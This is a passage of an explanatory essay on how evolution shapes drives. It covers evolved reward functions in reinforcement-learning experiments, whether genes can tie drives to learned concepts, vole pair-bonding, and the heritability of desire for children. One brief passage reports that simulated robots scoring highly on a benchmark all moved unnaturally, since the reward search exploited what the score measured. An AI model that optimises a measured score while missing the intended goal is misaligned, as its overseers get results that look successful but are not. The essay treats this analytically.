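In Sorg and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of proxy goals depends on how far away the payoff is compared with how far ahead the agent can plan. Humans can plan much further than eight steps ahead, but their grandchildren are decades away. Greater intelligence would therefore remove the advantage only if it closed most of the gap between planning distance and payoff. The experiment also searched for a new reward at every planning limit, so it doesn't show how much an agent would lose if it learned to plan further but kept its old reward. That is closer to what happened to humans, and if the loss were small, selection would have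 done little to change their drives.

Another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments gave the agent a faulty model of its world. The agent couldn't distinguish between the two squares of a dark room between it and the food. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, as though it might sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised it for going where its predictions tended to fail, so it took the long way round. It then ate about 90 meals per 1,000 steps, close to the maximum for any agent that avoided the room, compared with 14 when rewarded only for eating.

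The same reward worked well in a different world, where a giant fan blew the agent off course in a way its model didn't capture. The agent ate 78 meals per 1,000 steps there, compared with 34 when it was rewarded only for eating and 81 with a reward designed for that world. So some proxy goals can be useful in conditions they weren't selected for. An aversion to places where things keep going wrong is perhaps less fragile than the finely balanced dislike of thirst.

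Most of these comparisons leave out the search for a good reward, which may take thousands of trial lives. Bratman and colleagues built agents that use part of their limited computing power to search for a better reward while they act. In some simple tasks and in the board game Othello, these agents did better than agents that used all their computing power to pursue the original goal. An animal doesn't have to do this search itself, because it inherits its drives.

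### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In the grid experiments, a program calculates fitness and picks the best reward function. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, simulated births and deaths instead. Their agents move around a flat area looking for food, which gives them the energy they use to move and stay alive. An agent with plenty of energy is more likely to produce a child, while one that is old or short of energy is more likely to die. The child inherits its parent's reward function, with small random changes, but nothing that the parent learned.

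The reward at each step is:

reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × effort of moving

Selection acts on the two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive for almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya think that a reward for moving may help newborn agents, which have not learned anything yet, find their first meals, although it makes experienced agents waste energy.

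Where food was very easy to find, agents evolved hardly any preference for food or movement. They could presumably do well whatever they learned to want, so selection had little to act on, as with two foragers who always make the same choices.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators and let the sight of predators and other prey affect the prey's reward. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved something like fear, a negative reward for being near a predator. In the other two, most prey evolved an attraction to predators and a strong attraction to each other. Living in groups may have protected them well enough without fear. In one run, a fearful, solitary lineage and a bolder, more sociable one lived side by side for millions of steps before the fearful one became more numerous.

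They also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent that fell into one lost as much energy as ten pieces of food provided. In all five runs where the population survived, the agents evolved an attraction to the pitfalls rather than a fear of them. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, which made them a cue for food, so approaching them was often worth the risk.

Neither simulation could have produced a desire for offspring, because the reward can't depend on reproduction. Adding a third weight, for producing a child, would be a more direct test. A positive result would show only that a signal at the moment of birth is useful. These agents have no language, culture or concept of a descendant, so they couldn't come to want grandchildren by thinking about them.

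### How much depends on the list of candidates

An experiment can only find a reward that the experimenter has allowed for. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, loosened this restriction in the hungry–thirsty task by evolving small computer programs that calculate the reward. The best program did slightly better than the best of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 candidates. Giving the programs irrelevant random numbers as extra inputs slowed the search only a little. So the advantage of rewards other than fitness in this task doesn't depend on a short list of options. But Niekum still chose the variables that the programs could combine, and the world was the same small grid.

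Researchers now also use language models to write candidate rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this work back to Singh and colleagues and compares several methods on simulated robots. Two of the researchers watched 67 trained controllers for walking and crawling robots. Nine scored more than 75% on the benchmark's measure, and all nine moved unnaturally. A search for the best reward improves whatever the score measures, but the score may leave out something important. This also applies to the grid experiments, where "fitness" is a count of meals.

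Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use no outside score. A language model writes new rewards, and a reward is kept if the agent trained on it earns more of it than every other agent and a random agent do. This produces a wide variety of behaviour, but it can't show whether rewarding a proxy goal improves fitness more than rewarding fitness itself, because nothing in the system represents fitness.

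*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) instead uses something close to inclusive fitness as the reward. In one version, an agent receives a point for each living relative, weighted by genetic similarity. Another version rewards replication. The agent doesn't need to know what a relative is, because the simulation compares everyone's genes and gives it the total. No human brain receives a total like that. A person would have to work out who her descendants were from what she saw and what other people told her, and a drive would then have to respond to that conclusion.

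## Could genes tie a drive to an idea learned after birth?

Selection can strengthen a drive only if inherited differences between people affect it. A gene variant can make sugar taste sweeter by changing a receptor on the tongue. It is much harder to see what a variant could change to make someone care more about an idea she first understood at age ten.

### Four conditions for a genetic "knob"

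The forum post *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* compares an inherited influence on a goal to a knob on the genome, and argues that evolution had no compact way to find a knob for valuing genetic fitness and turn it up. The commenter who raised the example of grandchildren objects that understanding a concept doesn't create a knob for it. People could count grandchildren, but evolution did not turn up the desire for them and turn down the weaker proxies for fitness. The commenter suspects that genes affect adult goals in such a complicated way that some changes are impossible, or too rare for selection to find.

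The author replies by listing what selection would have needed. In general terms, the conditions are:

1. People sometimes want the goal and plan by it.
2. They act on those plans.
3. The plans succeed, instead of the planners overthinking things and dying.
4. Genes can raise or lower people's tendency to do all this.

The author thinks the first condition was not met for inclusive fitness, which would make the others irrelevant. The author accepts that the first condition may have been met for grandchildren, but suspects that the second and third were not.

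The commenter's evidence against a knob is weaker than it looks. Genes affect how much people like sweetness, but selection hasn't strengthened that liking without limit, because too much would do harm. Likewise, the wish for grandchildren could be weak because a stronger one brought no advantage, even though genes could have strengthened it. So the first and fourth conditions each need their own evidence.

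### When people learned that sex makes babies

Inclusive fitness fails the first condition for practically all of human history, because nobody had the concept before the twentieth century. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that biologists only recently came to understand causes of reproductive success such as reciprocal altruism, and that anyone trying to maximise inclusive fitness without such knowledge would fail.

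A woman who sees her daughter give birth can recognize the baby as her grandchild without understanding conception. But a man needs some idea of fatherhood to connect himself to his son's children, and anyone who wants to plan for grandchildren, for example by arranging a marriage, has to know that sex leads to births.

The anthropologists Holly Dunsworth and Anne Buchanan call this knowledge "reproductive consciousness". In an essay summarised by Wheat & Tares' *Sex Makes Babies* (2017), they argue that no other species knowingly has sex to procreate. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Do animals know that sex makes babies?*, Dunsworth found that no other scientist had examined the question. The closest work was Daniel Povinelli's research on whether apes understand gravity, which gave no reason to think they do. Chimpanzees are unlikely to have worked out that sex leads to birth,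 because most matings produce no offspring and, when one does, the birth comes nearly eight months later.

Nobody knows when humans worked out that sex leads to babies. Herders who kept only a few males for breeding presumably understood it, and herding goes back about 10,000 years. The knowledge is probably much older, because anthropologists have found some version of it almost everywhere. Bronisław Malinowski reported in the early twentieth century that the Trobriand Islanders, near New Guinea, believed the father played no part in conception. But Jezebel's *When Did Our Early Ancestors Figure Out Sex Makes Babies?* describes later findings that the islanders thought semen thickened menstrual blood into a foetus, while the child's spirit entered through the top of the woman's head. Peoples who have lived apart for tens of thousands of years may have inherited the basic idea from common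 ancestors or discovered it separately.

People often had the details of reproduction wrong. In Europe the role of semen was still uncertain in the eighteenth century, when Lazzaro Spallanzani dressed male frogs in trousers and found that the females' eggs no longer developed. Dunsworth's *Surprise! Semen Is Required* treats this experiment as one of many steps towards the answer. Many peoples in lowland South America believe that several men can contribute semen to one child, as UnHerd mentions. Among the Barí of Venezuela and Colombia, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues found that 80% of children with a recognised second father survived to fifteen, compared with 64% of the others. So the belief may have helped mothers, but a man who held it and wanted many descendants could have spent years bringing fish to a child who wasn't his.

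Foragers can still hold such a goal and act on it. The Aka, who hunt and gather in the forests of central Africa, told Barry and Bonnie Hewlett that frequent sex is hard work that couples do to have as many babies as possible. No doubt they enjoy it too, and modern foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. But the Aka's account makes it hard to argue that ancestral humans could not have planned to have children, so the first two conditions were probably met at least some of the time. Whether the third was met depends on how good people's judgement was, and the Barí show how a sincere plan could go wrong.

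### Why genes can't point to a concept

Genes affect how brain cells grow, connect and respond to signals. They can build a circuit that runs from the sweet receptors on the tongue to a feeling of pleasure, because the nerves from the tongue enter the brain at the same place in everyone. The idea of a grandchild has no such fixed starting point. It forms over several years, in cells whose connections depend on what a particular child has seen and heard.

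Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) develops this into an argument. (Turner is also the TurnTrout who objected to Soares's question about silicon children.) If a developer wants to build an AI system that values trees, they can't write a program before training that checks how many trees the system believes exist. The system has no concept of a tree yet, and nobody can predict which parts of the network will encode it. Turner thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, starts out close to random, so the same problem applies to genes. They can build a detector for cute faces that connects to the retina, but not one that responds whenever a person thinks about death, her family or cheating on her partner.

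Genes would need only 34 bits to specify one of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex, since 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. Selection can add far more information than that. The problem is that the same neuron represents different things in different people. If neuron 9,482,113,004 helps to represent grandchildren in one woman and rain in her sister, a variant that connects it to pleasure will make the sister fond of rain. Averaged over all its carriers, such a variant has no advantage.

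Concepts might still form in roughly the same places in everybody. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth divide up the work very differently. An inherited circuit connected to the place where the idea of a person usually forms would miss that idea in blind people, and they would care less about others, which they do not.

That argument seems too strong, because some learned abilities have a predictable location in the brain. People who learn to read develop a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds to written words, in nearly the same spot whether they read English or Chinese. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so genes can't have evolved to put a reading region there. In 2011, Lior Reich and colleagues found that the same region responds to Braille in people blind from birth. Inherited wiring between larger brain regions presumably makes that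 spot the most suitable for reading. However, the region contains a vast number of neurons and responds to words in general. A circuit that measured its total activity might detect that someone was reading, but not whether the text was about grandchildren or rain.

Turner is less certain than his title suggests. He gave a less than 4% chance that evolution had produced a detector for thoughts about other people. His estimate of the chance that it had produced detectors for several interesting mental events rose to 8% after he talked with another researcher, then fell to 3% when he read about a 1950s critique of the claim that chicks peck by instinct. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%. By then researchers had developed gradient routing, a way of training a neural network so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of it. Turner thought it possible that genes also steer some kinds of learning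 into particular areas of the brain.

Critics have pointed out that hearts evolved even though the genome contains no picture of the finished heart. But a heart takes nearly the same form in everybody, so a variant that alters its growth has similar effects in most carriers. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes a different objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022), citing evidence from behaviour genetics that people's values are partly heritable. This evidence shows that genes affect values, but mathematical ability is heritable too, and no gene contains algebra. A variant may affect a value by changing how quickly a brain region learns or how anxious a person is, and it will then change many other things as well.

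*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further than Turner, arguing that genes cannot possibly specify an adult who wants a highly abstract goal and do so reliably, whatever the environment. Because selection acts on genomes and not on finished brains, the post compares it to building an AI system by choosing only the architecture and the training settings. The comparison is good, but a variant can spread without being that reliable. If it made 60 out of every 100 carriers want grandchildren more, in the places where they lived, it could spread as long as the gains to those 60 outweighed any harm to the other 40.

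### Training a response instead of wiring it

Steven Byrnes, who debated human motives with Cannell, has proposed how genes could tie a drive to a learned idea without specifying where the brain will store it. He divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. Genes build the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its reactions are innate. The learning part includes the cortex and acquires nearly all its content during life. Circuits between the two learn to predict the steering part's reactions.

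Suppose a forager meets a leopard. Its growl and sudden movement set off an innate alarm. At the same moment, some pattern of activity in her cortex represents the leopard. The predicting circuit receives signals from much of the cortex, and it strengthens its connections with whichever cells happen to be active when the alarm goes off. A simple version of the learning rule is:

change in prediction = learning rate × (actual alarm − predicted alarm)

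With a learning rate of 0.5 and a full alarm of 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three encounters. When a cousin then mentions a leopard at the stream, the same pattern becomes active and her heart pounds, although she can't see or hear the animal. No gene had to specify which cells represent leopards. Her sister's brain represents them with different cells, and the same rule strengthens those instead. The rule works equally well for a blind person who knows leopards only by sound and smell.

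Under this rule, if she thinks about a leopard and her senses trigger no alarm, the prediction should drop from 0.875 to about 0.44, and she would lose her fear after a few evenings of such thoughts. Byrnes avoids this problem by supposing that the steering part corrects the prediction only when it has clear evidence, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Genes can also make some links easier to learn than others. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed edited videos to rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and had no fear of snakes. In the videos, another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. The monkeys that saw the snake video became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower video did not become afraid of flowers. A commenter on Turner's essay describes a similar theory that people may be born without a fear of snakes or spiders but with a visual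 system that draws extra attention to those shapes, which gives them more chances to learn to fear them.

In another reply, the researcher Jan Kulveit points out that organisms were regulating their food, growth and mating long before any of them had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals about the state of the body, such as hunger or a racing heart, and learned to predict them along with its other inputs. Kulveit's example is that the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off evolutionarily old chemical responses in the body. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anybody knows that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

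Another commenter calls the general solution "proxy matching" and illustrates it with imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a crude innate detector that responds to large moving things nearby. The nearest one is usually a parent, and while the chick follows it, a learned circuit forms a much more detailed picture of that individual. After that, the chick follows its parent and ignores other moving things. If a human reaches the chick before the parent does, the chick follows the human instead. The commenter suggests that jealousy develops in two stages. Attraction first fixes on a particular person, and then innate responses to gaze, smiles and touch become attached to the idea that this person is attracted to somebody else.

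Turner told this commenter that he couldn't see how the proposal showed that genes could reliably locate learned concepts. Another critic had also appealed to rough innate proxies, and Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the senses can detect, so it doesn't face the obstacle he describes. He asked that critic what innate signal could reliably pick out the idea of being cheated, and found every candidate he could think of implausible. Both sides accept that inherited rewards shape learned values indirectly. They seem to disagree mainly about how abstract an idea can become before no innate signal correlates with it closely enough to train a response.

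Genes might also identify a concept by examples. An inherited circuit could store a few compressed images of trees and, once the brain matured, connect pleasure to whichever neurons responded most strongly to those images. Nobody has found such a circuit. It would also be little use for tying pleasure to one's own grandchildren, because a granddaughter looks much like any other little girl.

### Testing the accounts on beliefs about children

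Neither Turner nor Byrnes claims that inherited drives respond only to sensations. A father's grief at a telegram reporting his son's death is evidence against that claim. Turner rejects an inherited detector for the thought of death, and Byrnes's predicting circuits explain how people could grieve without one. Years of company and affection have linked the idea of the son to many expected pleasures, and the news removes them all at once. This explanation is incomplete, because a father whose son emigrated twenty years ago and seldom writes has few such pleasures to lose, yet the telegram may hurt him just as much.

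A father's doubts about paternity are harder to explain. If nobody has ever deceived him, he has had no experience that could train a reaction to the idea that a child isn't his. The strength of his reaction may come from jealousy over the mother. If so, a man should react much less strongly when he learns that a child isn't his but that nobody has been unfaithful.

In 1994, a clinic in Cannes, France, gave two newborn girls to the wrong mothers. The families discovered the mistake ten years later and met, but each kept the girl it had raised. A single case can't settle much, and the parents had had ten years to grow attached. Still, the families' choice fits a drive trained by daily contact better than one controlled by an inherited detector for the idea of descent.

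The same reasoning applies to a grandmother. She has held babies before, and their faces and smell triggered an innate pleasure. Her predicting circuits have attached this pleasure to the idea of a baby in the family, so she is delighted when her daughter says she is pregnant. A genetic variant that increased the pleasure of holding babies would probably increase this delight too. To that extent, genes can strengthen the wish for grandchildren without locating the concept of a grandchild in the brain.

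But she comes to want whatever predicts the original pleasure. If a neighbour's baby feels just as good to hold, training will give it the same value. A grandson in a distant camp whom she will never meet predicts no pleasure, though he adds as much to her fitness as one who lives next door. Training can favour her own descendants only if some innate signal differs between them and other children, and such a signal may well exist. People seem to treat the sight of their mother caring for a newborn as a sign that the baby is a sibling, and the sight of a daughter nursing could work in a similar way for a grandmother.

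No comparable signal rises with the total number of her descendants. She can't sense the difference between having eight living grandchildren and having nine unless she counts them, and the count is a learned idea.

Other people's approval could link a drive to a learned idea. Where neighbours honour a woman for having many grandchildren, each new one brings her respect, and her brain can learn to associate more grandchildren with more respect. Perhaps this is partly how noble families came to care so much about their line. But the underlying drive is then a desire for respect, and it will lead people to seek cattle or piety where those are honoured instead. A genetic variant that strengthened this desire would make people keener on whatever their neighbours admired.

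### Why new drives could not replace the old ones

Even if genes could build a reward for having descendants, hunger would still be hard to remove. The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued since the 1980s that evolution tends to preserve features on which many others depend, an effect he calls generative entrenchment. He compared development to a combination lock in which the right position for each wheel depends on the wheels before it. Changing the last wheel affects none of the others, but changing the first means resetting all the rest.

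Suppose a change in one feature has a 5% chance of disrupting each feature that depends on it. If only one feature depends on it, 95% of changes are safe. With 20 dependent features, about 36% are safe, and with 100, only 0.6% are. Developmental lock-in can therefore preserve a poor design for hundreds of millions of years. One example is the human retina, which Yudkowsky says no engineer would have built. Its light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals, so the fibres have to pass back through the retina, which leaves a blind spot.

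A great deal depends on drives such as hunger. A newborn has to suck within hours of birth, and she cries when she is cold or hungry. If her only motive were to have many descendants, she would do neither, because she doesn't know what a descendant is or that drinking milk would help her have any. Children usually learn how babies are made only after years of eating, playing and clinging to their parents.

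Those early drives also guide learning. A child finds out which foods are filling because her hunger fades, and which adults are safe because some of them comfort her. If a mutation took away these feelings, she would lose the signals that could have taught her what keeps people alive. The innate alarm in Byrnes's account likewise has to work before she can learn to fear the word "leopard".

*Thou Art Godshatter* imagines a human engineer who, once people can reason, turns every drive into a belief such as "fatty foods usually improve your fitness" and lets people reason from those beliefs about what to do. Selection can't make all these changes at once as the engineer can, because children in each generation have to survive with the changes made so far. A child who lost the taste for fat before acquiring the belief would be worse off, and the belief would bring no benefit while she still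 had the taste. Using reason to get the existing rewards was a far simpler change. Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of selection might produce people who care only about fitness.

Lock-in is a much weaker obstacle to adding a drive than to removing one. Genes often evolve new functions after an accidental duplication, because one copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. A commenter under *The heritability of human values* notes that innate rewards change with age through development, without any learning, as when sexual desire increases at puberty. By then a child already has most everyday concepts. A drive could likewise begin at forty, when a person has understood for decades what grandchildren are, and no infant would depend on it. So the order of development within a life explains why adults still get hungry, but not why they don't also acquire a powerful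 craving for grandchildren in middle age.

### Voles that prefer a particular partner

Experiments on voles give the most direct evidence that a genetic change can attach a drive to something learned. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs, while male meadow voles mate with several females and don't stay with them. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to put extra copies of the gene for a vasopressin receptor into the brains of male meadow voles. Vasopressin is a hormone. They targeted the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, where male prairie voles have many more of these receptors than meadow voles do.

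Each male lived with a female for a while, then could choose between her and a stranger. The treated males spent much more time huddled against their partner than the stranger, while untreated males showed no preference. A drug that blocks one type of receptor for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, prevented the effect.

A male vole's DNA doesn't describe his partner. He learns to recognize her after they meet, mostly by smell. The extra receptors seem to have changed his response to recognizing her, so that the smell of one familiar female became rewarding. A gene can therefore influence a learned attachment by setting the conditions under which whatever the animal is learning at the time becomes attractive, without specifying where the brain stores what was learned.

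Later studies complicated this account. Researchers had thought that a stretch of repetitive DNA beside the gene gave prairie voles their pattern of receptors, and therefore their pair-bonding. In 2006, Sabine Fink, Laurent Excoffier and Gerald Heckel found this DNA in 23 of 25 rodent species, including many that don't form pairs. Two years later, Alexander Ophir, Jerry Wolff and Steven Phelps studied male prairie voles in outdoor enclosures. The number of receptors in the ventral pallidum did not predict which males were faithful, but the number in areas involved in spatial memory did.

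In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues bred prairie voles that lacked a working receptor for oxytocin, a closely related hormone. These voles still preferred their partners and raised their young, although earlier experiments with drugs had suggested that prairie voles couldn't form pairs without the receptor. Perhaps other systems take over when an animal has never had the receptor.

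These findings rule out a single gene for monogamy, but they don't contradict Lim and colleagues' result that changing the expression of one gene altered what the males wanted. The harder limit is that the males learned to want a partner, whom they could smell and who was there while the hormone was acting. A hoped-for number of grandchildren has no smell and is never present at any particular moment.

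### Which changes genes could have made

The obstacles differ a good deal from one possible change to another.

| Change | What it would require | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| More delight at the prospect of a grandchild | A stronger pleasure in babies, or faster learning of what leads to it | None known, if people differ genetically in these traits |
| A new attachment to a daughter's children in middle age | A drive that starts late and responds to a cue such as the daughter nursing | Several parts have to work together, though most exist already |
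| A wish for as many surviving grandchildren as possible | An innate signal that rises with the number | The senses supply none, and other people's respect is an unreliable substitute |
| A wish for inclusive fitness | A concept that people actually have | Nobody had it until the twentieth century |
| Any of these in place of hunger and affection | Infants who survive without cue-based drives | Infants would die before they learned the concept |

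The last two changes were effectively blocked for our ancestors, but the third was only difficult. A society that honours large families can produce something like it, and selection could favour people who easily learn to value large families. However, a genetic variant that made this easier to learn would probably also affect what else people learn from their neighbours.

The first two changes look possible with the kinds of mechanisms that voles and chicks already have. If our ancestors' delight in grandchildren stayed moderate, genes' inability to access concepts is a poor explanation. A stronger feeling probably brought no net advantage, for instance because a woman who doted on her daughter's baby had less time to find food for her own youngest child.

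## Does contraception make selection favour a desire for children?

For most of human history, couples who had sex regularly could expect to have babies. Parents grew attached to a baby mostly after birth, while feeding and carrying it, so a strong wish for children beforehand would often have made little difference. With reliable contraception, couples can have regular sex without having children. If human drives stayed tied to cues because a more direct goal brought no advantage, selection should now begin to favour people who want children for their own sake. Contraception is therefore a kind of natural experiment, but its effect is hard to isolate because schooling, work and child mortality changed at about the same time.

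### Why birth control makes desire matter more

The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* suggests that the modern environment favours people who consciously want children, because a strong sex drive is no longer enough. For this to happen, the desire only has to have more effect on how many children people have. It doesn't have to become stronger or more variable.

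We can use invented numbers to illustrate how large the change could be. Suppose that the desire for children has a heritability of 0.3 and matters equally in men and women.

| | Without birth control | With birth control |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of children | 6 | 2 |
| Extra children if desire is one standard deviation stronger | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Extra children as a share of the average | 1.7% | 20% |
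| Rise in average desire per generation (standard deviations) | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Time for a rise of one standard deviation | 5,400 years | 450 years |

The fourth row is the third row multiplied by the heritability, as in the breeder's equation. Selection on the desire for children is twelve times as strong with birth control, partly because desire has more effect on births and partly because one extra child is a larger proportional increase when families are small.

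The evidence suggests that children from large families do not go on to have fewer children of their own. If they did, wanting more children would bring no lasting advantage. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites one study in which the number of grandchildren rose almost in proportion to the number of children, and another that found the same genetic influences on both. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) finds no evidence that the wealth or education of small families eventually leads to more descendants.

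### Aarssen's "parenting drive"

The biologist Lonnie Aarssen has predicted that selection will spread an intrinsic attraction to parenthood, which he calls a "parenting drive". Aarssen and Altman (2012), in *Fertility Preference Inversely Related to ‘Legacy Drive’ in Women*, argue that this drive had little chance to evolve earlier because men largely controlled women's fertility. Women who didn't want children had them anyway and passed on whatever genes had contributed to their reluctance. Men became fathers mainly because they wanted sex or a legacy. Many women can now choose leisure or a career instead. Aarssen and Altman think that people have evolved both a drive for leisure and a wish to leave something of themselves behind, which personal achievements can satisfy as well as children can. But women who remain childless don't pass on their preferences, so selection now acts strongly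 against those preferences.

The argument's history is too sweeping, since women in many foraging societies can leave their husbands and have some say in when they have sex. The argument also implies that men, who were always freer to act on their preferences, should want more children than women. Aarssen and Altman surveyed 351 men and 764 women at a Canadian university, mostly students, and found that they wanted almost the same number of children, on average 2.20 for men and 2.24 for women. Aarssen and Altman suggest that men's reproduction may have depended much more on their sex drive than on wanting children. This seems right and may be true of women too, in which case the prediction doesn't need the claim about male control.

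The rest of the survey offers only slight support. Women who cared more about fame or about making discoveries wanted somewhat fewer children (correlations of −0.10 and −0.16), and women who wanted to inspire others with their religious beliefs wanted somewhat more (0.17). None of these correlations appeared in men. Even the largest accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how many children women wanted, and the survey measured neither genes nor births.

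Aarssen and Altman also expect very fast change, with few children inheriting a "childfree" disposition even in the next generation, but a simple calculation suggests slower change. In 2008, about 18% of American women in their early forties had no children. Suppose childlessness depended entirely on a disposition that follows a bell curve and has a heritability of 0.3, that the same was true of men, and that all parents had the same number of children. The childless share would then fall from 18% to about 16% in one generation. The fall is small because many people who do have children are only slightly keener on having them than those who don't, and they pass on much the same genes.

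### Two models of recovering fertility

Collins and Page estimated what selection might do to the world's population. The United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen to a low level, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with a version of the breeder's equation:

change in fertility over five years = (h² / g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the heritability of that number, and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation. θ is the average number of children in a family, with each family counted once for every child in it. If one woman has no children, another has two and a third has four, f is 2. Two of the six children come from a family of two and four come from a family of four, so θ is 3.3.

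Collins and Page set h² at 0.3 and g at 6, and assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently at a constant average rate. In that distribution θ equals f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3/6, or 0.05 children per woman, every five years, whatever level it starts from. Over 85 years it rises by 0.85, so a region starting at 1.6, roughly Europe's level in the early 2010s, would reach 2.45.

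| Children per woman, 2095–2100 | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population in 2100 would be 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new cultural or environmental change that lowers fertility. They also don't identify which inherited traits are responsible. These could include a preference for children, but also conscientiousness, physical fertility and the ability to attract a partner.

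Recent births have not followed this path. In an earlier working paper, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Jason Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad recovery. But Spain's fertility had fallen to 1.16 children per woman by 2022, and South Korea's fell from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.72 in 2023. In Collins and Page's model, selection would take 20 years to reverse South Korea's four-year decline. These figures don't rule out selection, because fertility might have fallen even further without it, and other causes can easily hide its effect.

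A 2014 model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, allows for such causes. Each person acquires a preference from their parents and a lifestyle from the people around them. As Collins and Page explain the model, many people in a high-fertility society may already prefer a life with few children but have nobody to copy. Once a few people adopt this lifestyle, it spreads quickly and fertility drops. People who prefer large families despite the alternative then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility recovers. But if new lifestyles keep appearing, each may attract people who resisted the earlier ones, and fertility can stay low indefinitely.

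The preferences in this model could pass from parents to children through upbringing alone, so even a real recovery would not prove that human drives had changed genetically. A shrinking population would not prove that they hadn't, either. Suppose women who want large families have 1.25 daughters on average, and three quarters of those daughters also want large families. Other women average a third of a daughter, and all of their daughters share their mothers' preference. Each woman who wants a large family is then replaced, on average, by only 0.94 daughters who want the same, so the population declines. Yet such women eventually make up about two thirds of it, even if they start as a small minority. Population size is therefore a poor test of Aarssen's prediction, and researchers need to look at the desire itself.

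### How heritable are family size and the wish for children?

Most estimates of how much genes influence the number of children people have come from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so a greater resemblance between identical twins points to genetic influence. Among Danes born between 1953 and 1959, the correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins. The review *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports a resulting heritability of around 0.30, which means that genetic differences accounted for about 30% of the variation in number of children. The home the twins shared had no significant effect, and the remaining 70% came from things that differed between them, such as their partners, and from measurement error. Twin samples are not entirely typical, because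 they contain no only children and the tendency to have fraternal twins is partly heritable.

The same Danish survey asked when people had first tried to have a baby, which is closer to a measure of desire. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, found a stronger genetic influence on this than on the number of children. The heritability of age at first trying was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men. But only about a tenth of the genetic variation in number of children overlapped with that in age at first trying.

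American data link genes to the wish for children more directly. Collins and Page cite heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for the number of children that people desire, consider ideal or expect. The higher figures may not reflect desire alone, because the number a person expects also depends on whether she thinks she will marry. *Biodemographic Modeling of the Links Between Fertility Motivation and Fertility Outcomes* (Miller, Bard and colleagues, 2010) found that genes influenced how many children Americans had partly by influencing how many they wanted. This is the best evidence that selection can currently act on a desire, because the desire for children is partly heritable and people who want more children have more.

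Studies that measure DNA give lower estimates of heritability. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* found that common genetic variants explained 10% of the variation in number of children among 4,865 British and Dutch women. A more recent Dutch estimate, in *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits*, was 12.8%, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. These methods miss rare variants, so they probably underestimate heritability. Still, if Collins and Page had used a heritability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, their predicted rise would have been a third as large.

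The genetic variants that affect family size may differ between countries. In 2017, Tropf, Lee and colleagues combined data on 35,062 people from seven populations in Europe, the United States and Australia (*Mega-analysis quantifies ‘hidden heritability’ due to heterogeneity*). They tested whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also had more similar numbers of children, and whether this depended on their living in the same population. Living in the same population made no difference for height, but for number of children, 75% of the genetic influence found within populations disappeared when they looked for effects common to all seven. If common variants explained 10% of the variation within each country, for example, only 2.5 percentage points would come from effects shared by every country. Their simulations suggest that this is most likely because genes have different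 effects in different environments or because the populations' measurements aren't comparable. A variant that leads to larger families in Estonia today might have no effect in Australia, or in Estonia two generations from now.

Genetic influence on family size has changed over time. In Denmark, the heritability of family size was close to zero before fertility began to fall in the late nineteenth century, rose to 0.4 or more during the fall, dropped again, and returned to about 0.4 after the pill arrived and social norms loosened. *The Biodemography of Fertility* links this pattern to the demographer Richard Udry's hypothesis that genes affect family size more when people are freer to choose it. Records of 100,000 pairs of siblings in the Dutch province of Zeeland show a similar rise in the nineteenth century, especially among women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate.

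Those nineteenth-century couples had no pill, so the decisive change was probably people's ability and willingness to limit births by any method, including withdrawal and abstinence. We would expect low heritability before then if people already differed in how much they wanted children but the difference hardly affected births. The low heritability doesn't prove this, because nobody measured what those couples wanted. It could also have arisen because selection tends to remove genetic variation in anything that strongly affects reproduction.

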